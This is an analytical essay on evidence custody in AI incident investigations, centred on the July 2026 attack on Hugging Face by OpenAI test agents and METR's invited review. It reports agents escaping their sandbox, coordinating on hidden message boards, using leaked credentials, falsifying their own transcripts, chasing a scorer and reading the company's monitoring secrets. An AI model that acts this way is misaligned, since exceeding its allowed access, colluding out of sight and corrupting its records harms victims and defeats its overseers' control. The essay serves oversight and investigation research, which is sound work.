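# Chain of custody and provenance of AI incident evidence released to outside investigators

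## What evidence an AI incident leaves and what investigators must establish about it

Chain of custody is the documented sequence of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. Provenance is the evidence's origin, meaning which system or person produced it, when, and by what process. Both ideas are older than computers. Specialists in digital forensics, the recovery and study of data from electronic devices, have adapted them to files and disks, and they now matter for AI incidents as well. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) uses the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which is one or more events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

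Their paper concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. When an agent does harm, the developer (the company that built or ran it) usually holds most of the evidence. A custodian is whoever holds a piece of evidence at a given time, so the developer is usually the main one. Outside investigators start with what the developer hands over and what other parties happen to have kept.

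In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The main outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study risks from AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices on records that OpenAI supplied. This was an invited review, in which outsiders investigate on terms agreed with the developer and have no legal power to compel evidence.

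### What remains after an incident, and who holds it

The central record is the transcript, the log of one agent run, which contains the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, its actions and the results that came back. An agent consists of a model plus scaffolding, the code that assembles the model's prompts, passes its commands to tools and filters its output. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to log the inputs and outputs of every component. If the scaffolding cut off an error message before the model received it, the agent might fail to fix a fault in its program. An investigator with only the model's log would think the agent had ignored the problem. The scaffolding's log would show that the model never received the message.

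The machines an agent runs on also keep records of network connections, logins and file changes, and the parties it connects to keep their own. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the July attack, which covers about 17,600 attacker actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face staff recovered these actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox (a rented, isolated environment for running programs) and matched them against the company's platform logs. A victim and a hosting provider can therefore together hold enough records to reconstruct much of an attack, but they do not normally have the agent's instructions and reasoning.

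| Evidence | Usual holder | What an investigator can learn from it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Developer | What the agent received, wrote and did, step by step | Runs break off early; an agent may plant false entries |
| Infrastructure logs | Developer or its cloud supplier | Connections, logins and file changes, apart from the agent's own account | New entries overwrite old ones |
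| Model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that fix how a model responds) | Developer | Whether the model does the same thing again under the same conditions | Secret, and of little use without the exact version and settings |
| Training records | Developer | Why the model tended to act as it did | Causes are hard to isolate, even for the developer |
| Victim's server logs | Victim | What reached the victim's systems, and when | No instructions, no reasoning |
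| Hosting companies' records | Cloud, sandbox and internet providers | Traffic and commands on other people's machines | Outsiders may need a court order |
| User settings | User | Which accounts and permissions the agent had | Users supply them voluntarily |
| Physical devices | Owner, police or manufacturer | Stored data and sensor readings | Switching the device off can erase its memory |

Training records are the least obvious entry. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues point out that even OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each seemingly beneficial alone, may have combined badly. An outside investigator could not have formed that hypothesis without the change log.

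Their paper also matches each kind of record to the causes it helps test. They sort causes into system factors (training, scaffolding and other design choices), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools or a web page containing malicious text) and cognitive errors (observable failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly). System documentation helps mainly with system factors, and a user's prompt mainly with contextual factors. The model's reasoning traces, responses and actions, along with log metadata such as timestamps and identifiers, help test all three.

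Public information only partly explains EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an email with hidden instructions could make the office assistant reveal confidential data. From the published advisories, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had missed both the malicious input and the harmful output, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a user's request or had recognised it as hostile and complied anyway. The two faults would call for different repairs. To determine which had occurred, they would want the activity logs, the reasoning traces, and the documentation and change logs for the defences and the later patch. The reasoning traces would still leave some doubt because, they note, a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer.

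Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports contain the less sensitive material, including redacted logs, and that developers keep complete logs and give them to investigators on request. The recommendation is sensible about what to keep, but it does not explain how an investigator would know that the logs they receive are the ones the developer kept, or that those logs were accurate to begin with.

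### Four questions about any record

Besides provenance, an investigator needs to establish integrity (a record has not changed since a stated moment), completeness (a set holds every record that belongs in it), and truth (events happened as the record describes). A file with a well-documented history looks trustworthy in general, so it is easy to treat evidence that nobody altered it as evidence that its contents are true.

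In a hypothetical case, a coding agent deletes a customer's database at 14:05 and writes in its own log that it only listed the files. At 14:20 its machine restarts, and the last few minutes of the log are lost. The next morning an engineer copies the log, computes a fingerprint of the file and sends both to an investigator, who finds that the fingerprint matches. The log's provenance is sound because it comes from that agent's run. Its integrity is established from that morning onward, but nobody can say whether it was altered in the hours before. The evidence is also incomplete, and the most important log entry, that the agent only listed the files, is false.

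The customer's database server, however, recorded a deletion at 14:05. An investigator who takes entries from that server's log and looks for their counterparts in the agent's log will find the mismatch. This is called a tracing test, which samples items from one set of records and looks for them in another. It works here because the server's log was on a machine that the agent's log-keeping did not affect.

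OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave to the METR team were unredacted, and the team saw no sign of redaction. But METR reports that most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity and that about 7% contained tool calls the agents had falsified.

### The ordinary routine of digital custody

Forensic practice has a settled routine for maintaining the integrity and custody of evidence. *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response* (Kent, Chevalier and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out this routine for organisations that investigate break-ins on their own computers. When the evidence may be used in legal or disciplinary proceedings, the steps are roughly as follows.

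1. Preserve the original. The analyst isolates the system and ranks the sources by their likely value, by how soon the data would disappear and by the effort of getting them. If nobody yet knows whether the evidence will matter, the default is to keep it.
2. Copy it. A bit-for-bit image captures deleted files and leftover fragments, whereas an ordinary backup captures only the files and folders in current use. A write-blocker, a device or program that stops the computer from writing to the disk, protects the original meanwhile. The analyst makes a master copy and a working copy.
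3. Hash it. The analyst computes a hash of the original before copying, a hash of the copy afterwards, and then a hash of the original once more, to confirm that the copying changed nothing. The hashes go onto read-only media or paper, in a secure place.
4. Log every transfer: each person who held the evidence, what they did to it and at what time. Ideally one person at the scene acts as evidence custodian and does all the labelling and recording.
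5. Analyse the working copy only, and write down each step and tool so that another analyst can repeat the work.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from a file of any length. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, so two parties who each hold a copy can compare hashes to learn whether their copies are identical. The comparison doesn't show what happened to the file before someone computed the first hash.

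Outsiders usually receive evidence from a large company as an export, which is a copy of selected records, rather than as a disk. A careful custodian adds a manifest, which lists the exported files and usually gives a hash for each. The recipient can use the hashes to confirm that every listed file arrived intact, but not that the list is complete. The custodian may also redact records or reports before release by removing or masking parts of them. Some material may go into a sealed annex, which only named readers receive, under restriction.

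The international standard in this field, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), provides vocabulary that is useful for AI cases. It separates collection, which means gathering physical items, from acquisition, which means making "a copy of data within a defined set". For a seized laptop, that set is easy to define as everything on the disk. When the data sits on a developer's research cluster, whoever writes the search query decides what the evidence is, before any copying or hashing begins. The standard also distinguishes spoliation, which is any change to evidence that lowers its value, from tampering, which is deliberate spoliation. A restart that wipes the end of a log is spoliation if someone could have prevented it, even if nobody meant any harm.

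### Where AI incidents strain the routine

Companies have always investigated break-ins on their own systems, and the NIST guide assumes that they will. Usually the intruder comes from outside and the company is the victim. After an AI incident, however, the company that holds the logs is often also the one whose product, safeguards and staff decisions are in question. OpenAI says in its technical report on the Hugging Face attack that it engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings, but OpenAI still held the evidence. METR's team could ask for further data sets, and received several, but it could not take data directly from OpenAI's infrastructure or query the model chiefly responsible, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. That was a reasonable safety measure and arguably good preservation, but it ruled out the rerun that Ezell and colleagues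 count among an investigator's needs.

Logs may also be gone before outside investigators arrive. Kent and colleagues warned in 2006 that systems overwrite their log files as new events occur. AI developers also limit how long they keep data, for reasons of privacy and cost. According to Ezell and colleagues, who checked the policies in May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. On a 30-day schedule, an investigator who arrives two months after an unnoticed incident finds the ordinary logs gone, even if nobody did anything wrong. These terms govern customers' data, and a developer may keep records of its internal tests for a longer or shorter time. Ezell and colleagues propose a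 default period that the developer extends once an investigation looks likely, and longer storage from the start for risky uses, such as agents with access to a user's accounts. The proposal depends on someone noticing the incident in time, and it doesn't help with customers who have zero-retention agreements, for whom they suggest only stricter eligibility.

METR's team had about 1,300 transcripts, and a single one often ran to many millions of tokens, the units of about a word or less in which models read and write text. People cannot read that much in a few days or even a few months, so the team gave most of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. When another model analyses the copy, analysis is no longer a neutral last step, because the investigator also needs a record of which files that model opened, what it searched for and what it left out. The ISO/IEC standard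 gives no guidance on this because it does not cover analysis.

The hardest problem is that an agent may be able to write to the systems that record it. To guard against intruders who alter logs, Kent and colleagues advise sending copies at once to a separate, secured log server. This protects the record only while the intruder cannot get into that server or interfere with what reaches it. An agent that runs inside the developer's own infrastructure starts much closer to that server than an outside intruder does. In late June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on a server that supplied software packages to its research machines. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and preserved its storage, as forensic manuals prescribe. A hash computed that day could show whether the storage changed afterward, but not whether the agents had changed it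 during the nine days or so before, when they were in a position to do so.

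## What OpenAI released about the Hugging Face attack, and when

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI system must break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a string that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them from 7 July 2026, with some safeguards off to measure their full ability. It meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, but they could all reach Artifactory, the server that supplied software packages. Many of the tasks had no solution. On 8 July stuck agents began leaving each other messages in the names of folders on Artifactory, and agents also exploited a flaw in the server to get onto the internet. On 10 July one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public data set and posted them on this improvised message board. The next day agents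 uploaded a malicious data set that made a Hugging Face server reveal its secrets, and by the afternoon they were running commands there. By 13 July, according to OpenAI, they had run code on 41 of the servers that process Hugging Face's data sets and had downloaded four private code repositories. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack.

### The custodians and the outsiders

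OpenAI held most of the evidence: the transcripts, the contents of Artifactory, and the alerts and logs from its own network. It also had the storage from the earlier Artifactory server, which it took offline on 5 July. Agents in training runs had been using that server as a message board since May. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), rebuilding the server cleared this first message board, so the preserved storage is probably the best remaining copy of those messages.

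Hugging Face held its platform logs and the agents' sandbox logs. The agents had encrypted many of the payloads they sent. In the account that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face staff say they deciphered most of them with openly available models, mainly GLM-5.2.

The third custodian was Modal, a cloud company. One of its customers was running CyberGym, a related benchmark, in an application that required no login. Agents took over that customer's container and used it to attack Hugging Face. Modal's only contribution to OpenAI's report is a brief quoted assurance that its platform and isolation held. Another company, which OpenAI calls only Organization 1, stored files that agents had uploaded with a customer's leaked credentials.

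Those files linked OpenAI to the attack. On 20 July its responders found Hugging Face credentials among them and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face also reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. Because the two companies had collected these matching records separately and for different reasons, OpenAI's responsibility for the attack is among the best-supported facts in the case.

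Meanwhile, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and wiped and reinstalled the machines they knew were compromised. OpenAI told METR that it made its copy of the later message board also on 20 July. OpenAI's report describes preserving the Organization 1 files before taking them down. The forensic routine would require copying the compromised machines before wiping them, but the report does not mention this.

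OpenAI gave outsiders two jobs. For one of them, CrowdStrike validated findings about the agents' actions on OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. OpenAI describes the firm as one of several experts "retained to assist counsel". Companies often hire forensic firms through their lawyers so that they can claim legal privilege over the work, although OpenAI does not give that as its reason. OpenAI does not list which findings CrowdStrike validated or which records it used, so readers cannot give the validation much weight.

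METR and Redwood Research took on the other job, assessing how the agents behaved, and reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the investigation.

### Five weeks of public statements

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had gained access to some internal data sets and several credentials. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it offers to the public, and on "an even more capable pre-release model".

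OpenAI revised that account within a week. On 28 July it described the second model as an internal research prototype never meant for release. It also named Artifactory as the way out of the sandbox and disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI had written in its original post that its security team discovered the activity internally, and an internal alert on 19 July did start the investigation. But according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the attack only when it asked for the stolen credentials to be revoked and was told they already had been.

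By then others in the industry were asking OpenAI for more information. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions on 23 July, according to Fortune (2026), and the next day a spokesperson promised a technical report without giving a date. On 25 July Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face then published a detailed technical timeline. Willison (2026), who writes a widely read software blog, linked to it on 28 July and said that OpenAI had not yet explained how its agents had escaped the sandbox.

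OpenAI gave a fuller account on 5 August, in a late addition to the programme of the Black Hat security conference. The account described the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's team was at OpenAI's offices that day for its second visit, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded both subjects.

All of these accounts came from the companies involved. The METR team started reading the transcripts on the evening of 29 July, and were the first outsiders known to have done so apart from OpenAI's own advisers.

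### What the METR team received on each visit

The agreement was for one visit of two days. OpenAI invited the team back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | About 150,000 at first, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | Interviews with about eight OpenAI researchers |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million | More interviews; an explanation of how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts |
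| 15–16 August | 1,196 from a new search, about 1,300 in all | The same 1.2 million | Information for checking how much the transcripts covered |

OpenAI's usage limits also affected how much text the team could get through. The team used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and OpenAI at first capped that use at 40 million tokens a minute. OpenAI raised the cap to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third.

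The data stayed at OpenAI's offices, as did the team's own notes at first. On 1 August OpenAI sent the investigators their half-written draft and supporting material. They did most of their later writing off the premises, where they could no longer check passages against the transcripts. They acknowledge this limitation in footnotes. In one anecdote, an agent agrees to sacrifice its own run for an experiment, but the team could not confirm that it did so.

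### How OpenAI chose the transcripts

OpenAI selected the first 285 or so runs by searching for what it called "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps". These included mentions of the Modal launchpad, the message board, the vulnerabilities that agents had exploited, and Hugging Face's web domain and internal systems. METR learned of this method only on the second visit, after it had submitted a first report. Such a search suits a security team reconstructing a break-in, but it is a poor basis for describing how the agents generally behaved, because it favours the runs that contain the most incriminating words.

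OpenAI selected the third set with a much simpler rule. It took every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the name of the Artifactory folder that held the message board, followed by "zz", the letters agents put at the start of their messages. That produced 1,074 transcripts from the internal research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can work out what this rule would miss, such as an agent that attacked Hugging Face without touching the main board. The earlier set partly fills this gap, since the two sets together contain about 1,300 different transcripts, so roughly 100 of the original 285 must have fallen outside the new rule.

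OpenAI ran the search itself because METR's team could not query OpenAI's systems. METR could propose a rule and judge whether the results looked right, but it had to trust that OpenAI had applied the rule to every run.

The team also worked directly with only part of the message-board data. The Artifactory folder held about 20 million files and directories, and the team used the 1.2 million whose names began with "zz". Most of those were fragments of larger files. Reassembled, they came to about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, plus a remainder the team could not classify. An OpenAI researcher helped the team examine the other 18.8 million entries. These did not look like deliberate messages, although more than 90% of a sample related to cheating on cyber tasks.

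### The broader request of 3 August

After the first visit, METR told OpenAI that it could not draw confident conclusions, partly because it did not know how OpenAI had put the data together. On the night of 3 August, METR sent a detailed proposal for a broader set of data that would make it more certain it had seen all the relevant activity. The proposal was optional, and to save time METR was willing to continue with the data it had, provided it could describe plainly what might be missing. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data, saying that reconstructing and sharing the complete data would take substantial additional time.

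That reason is believable, since OpenAI was still investigating the attack. Yet on 12 August, nine days after the proposal, OpenAI told the team it had collected a more complete set. By then METR had submitted a second report, warning that its transcripts held only a minority of the attack's activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and got a similar result. METR sent a revised request on 13 August, and OpenAI agreed to most of it the next day.

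METR attributes the third visit to the limitation in its second report, though OpenAI may just have needed the extra days to gather the data. Either way, the team's main leverage was its plan to publish the warning. The data it finally received was still narrower than its 3 August request.

The additional transcripts changed the findings. Until the third visit, the team thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages referred to a stage of a joint project. It was actually the name of an agent, usually one that gave hundreds of assignments to others. The team also discovered only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR had been willing to publish after the second visit, and a report published then would have included neither finding.

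### Seven questions and eighteen days

The agreement limited the investigation to seven questions: which models took part and whether OpenAI used them only for testing, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed to the behaviour. METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

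The answer to the seventh question was largely yes, which places part of the cause in the test rather than the model. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR's answer agrees with OpenAI's own count.

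OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because, according to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day. The team had no remit to check this claim. OpenAI chose 13 July as the day of the final significant attack on Hugging Face. That date is better supported, because Hugging Face reports cutting off the agents' access that day and the transcripts are consistent with this. But nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the team had almost no direct evidence for the first eleven days of the period.

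The agreement did not cover the training runs of May and early June, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs. The team also left out three subjects from its earlier post: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

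### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI and METR both published on 26 August. OpenAI's account includes much of what METR's could not, such as a table of events from 20 April to 20 July, most of them timed to the minute.

Some of what OpenAI released reflects badly on the company. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. One reason to believe these facts is that OpenAI had little to gain from inventing them. It's harder to know whether OpenAI left out other relevant facts. The 27 June alert falls within METR's dates, but none of the seven questions concerned how OpenAI's staff responded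 to it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handles incidents of this kind.

The report also covers 19 July, when agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of those agents ran on a different internal model and used keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. METR had no transcripts from that day.

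To explain the causes in training, OpenAI describes a review of millions of past runs. The review found that in one training run behind the internal research model, agents probed their surroundings more and more as training went on and were sometimes rewarded for it. OpenAI supports this with graphs, but to test them, an outsider would need the training records and the AI monitors that did the counting.

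The two reports overlap in their accounts of the attack, and OpenAI's sometimes fills gaps in METR's. For example, METR could not tell whether agents had used the administrator credentials they obtained on 13 July. According to OpenAI's table, agents forged a credential at 08:46 UTC and used it half an hour later to list Artifactory's users, groups and permissions.

OpenAI and METR differ more on motive. OpenAI writes in its report that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to know how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the flags, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong route. An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and judged that about 60 mainly wanted information on the scorer and about 30 wanted solutions or other agents' runs.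 METR had no time to check these labels closely and warns that the two motives are hard to separate. Still, in a summary posted the same day as its report, OpenAI also describes agents that had the right flag and continued the attack because of what they believed about the scorer. METR's account therefore seems better on this point. The difference matters for the diagnosis because an agent that wants to fool its examiner is a different problem from one that wants the answers.

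METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not cover checking the report's claims. Where METR and OpenAI agree, the corroboration is weaker than it would be from two separate investigations, because METR worked from OpenAI's data and OpenAI drew on METR's findings. The main evidence that did not pass through OpenAI is Hugging Face's, which could also be used to check an episode from before the attack. OpenAI says that on 26 May agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and run small relay programs there, and Hugging Face's servers may have recorded this.

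## The case for review by invited outsiders on agreed terms

OpenAI let METR's team see its records. People disagree about whether investigations of AI incidents should rely on the developer's permission. Some would keep this arrangement and improve its terms. Others want investigators with legal power to take evidence, or want logs that outsiders can check without trusting the developer.

Both parties to the August investigation, OpenAI and METR, are among the defenders of invited review. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "help validate safety claims, protect against blind spots, and increase transparency". METR wrote in its August report that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents", meaning cases in which an AI system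 acts against what its developer or users intended.

### What an invitation makes possible

An invitation is quick because it needs no statute, court order or official investigator. METR's team was reading transcripts nine days after OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible. METR considers it "very valuable to bring independent researchers in at an early stage", even though OpenAI's own understanding of the attack was still changing. Early access helps partly because logs expire, and partly because staff who are still gathering data for their own inquiry can supply more within days, as OpenAI's did in August.

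The records are also hard to get any other way. No law obliges a developer to show private researchers an agent's raw reasoning, yet OpenAI showed this team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Anthropic had earlier given METR unredacted internal documents and written answers, and let it interview key employees, for its review of the company's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had each given access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning.

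Developers sometimes invite outsiders who they know will look for faults, and some of these invitations have led to published criticism. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A METR staff member had done much the same at Anthropic in March, with a similar result.

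The July records also contained material that should not be published, including working Hugging Face credentials that agents had posted on the message board. Records of an incident involving a product in public use would also include customers' messages and files. On-site review lets a few named people read such material without taking a copy away. Copies on investigators' own computers could be stolen. On 31 August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a developer could reasonably cite the episode as a reason to keep transcripts in its own offices.

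### METR's July proposal and what OpenAI granted

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A propensity is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way. The Decoder's article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log misalignment incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely.

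METR would first establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards active, and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. It would also ask whether the agents tried to deceive people, whether separate copies of a model colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Finally, it would ask whether particular runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, strengthened the behaviour, whether the behaviour appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

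METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it suggests that a narrower one could come first to give the public and other affected parties the basic facts. The August investigation was roughly this first stage, and the access OpenAI gave reflects that.

| Access METR proposed in July | What METR's team had in August |
|---|---|
| Every model involved, to run and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use, but not the internal research model |
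| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected |
| Interviews with staff | Interviews with about eight researchers |
| Searches of training data by AI classifiers, for example to count similar incidents | None |
| For deeper work, experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes | None |

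The August investigation did well as a first stage. Four weeks after the agreement, it produced a long public account that corrected some of what outsiders had believed about the agents' motives. Most of the access it lacked is what an investigator would need to explain the agents' behaviour. With the items in the last two rows of the table, an outsider could test OpenAI's account of what in training caused that behaviour.

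A weakness of staging is that a developer who agrees to the narrow inquiry has not agreed to the long one. By the time the first report comes out, public interest may have faded, and the developer can say that outsiders have investigated. METR's proposal would work better if the developer committed to both stages at the start, with the second conditional on what the first found.

### The agreements since August

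Anthropic reportedly signed an agreement with METR in September 2026 for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR's team had spent only six days at OpenAI. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report but no investigation of an incident at Anthropic. This is weak evidence that there was none, because the list also omits the August report on the Hugging Face attack. If the work began in late September, the eight weeks had barely ended.

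More is public about OpenAI's next agreements. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's pledge to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for weeks or months. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. OpenAI hopes the assessors will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

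The terms agreed with the four show what a developer will currently accept when it invites outsiders in, although none of them is there to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements from the assessors' side. In the table, a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training.

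| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a separate test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
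| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, their raw reasoning, many transcripts | No published results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

For METR this is an improvement on August. It can now examine checkpoints and training transcripts, and Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within the run, although OpenAI chose the run. Mother Jones, a magazine whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, points to a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that the scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed in October.

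Goodfire's agreement is the least like an investigation. Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. He cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

Several of the terms would matter a great deal in an incident investigation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That is the right rule, but Apollo will have trouble telling whether OpenAI follows it, because an embarrassing record will often also contain trade secrets, and OpenAI decides whether the intellectual property exception applies.

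Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This procedure has some value for provenance, because the company may later have to answer for a formal attestation, unlike an employee's casual remark. But it also lets the company under examination decide whether a witness's account reaches the public. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a team ignored an alert, with no document to confirm it. If OpenAI declines to attest, readers learn that something is missing, but they may not learn that it concerned an alert.

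Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The most useful term is that Transluce will publish its requests, which ones OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can see where the assessors wanted to look and could not. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its complete findings. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of OpenAI's governance.

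### The incentive to disclose

One argument for invited review is that it makes developers more likely to disclose future incidents. A developer is usually the first to learn that its agents have misbehaved, and it may be the only one to know if the damage stays inside its own systems. If every admission leads to a hostile inquiry, staying quiet becomes the safer choice. METR writes that it wants to "reduce or counteract disincentives for voluntarily sharing important information" about such incidents.

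The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence for this argument because OpenAI could not have kept it quiet for long. By the time OpenAI worked out what its agents had done, Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and, according to The Decoder, contacted the FBI. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* argues that outsiders know about OpenAI's severe internal failures only because the agents happened to attack another company. That is plausible for the message boards in OpenAI's training runs and the 27 June alert, which OpenAI disclosed only after the attack.

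METR's *Frontier Risk Report* provides better evidence. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping test environments and trying to cover their tracks. METR published it in May, before the attack, and the four participating companies had voluntarily supplied extensive non-public information. If even some of the 44 incidents came from the companies' internal files, invited review revealed incidents that had no outside victim to report them.

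However, a friendly reviewer cannot protect a developer from everyone else. In November, California sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack just one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A developer deciding whether to disclose has to consider courts, customers and newspapers as well as METR, so considerate treatment by METR removes only a small part of the risk of disclosing.

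Invited review also has a selection problem. A developer gains from an outside review when the incident is already public, or when the facts look better than outsiders assume. It gains much less from inviting people to examine something bad that nobody else has noticed. Invited reviews are therefore likely to miss many of the worst hidden incidents, even if every review is honest and competent.

### The developer's control over the review

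Critics of the November agreements object mainly to how much OpenAI decides. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and selects the employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on much of what the assessors examine, or let it set different terms for each of them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, who considers interviews important because employees "tell you what you're missing". She says that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees at all and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

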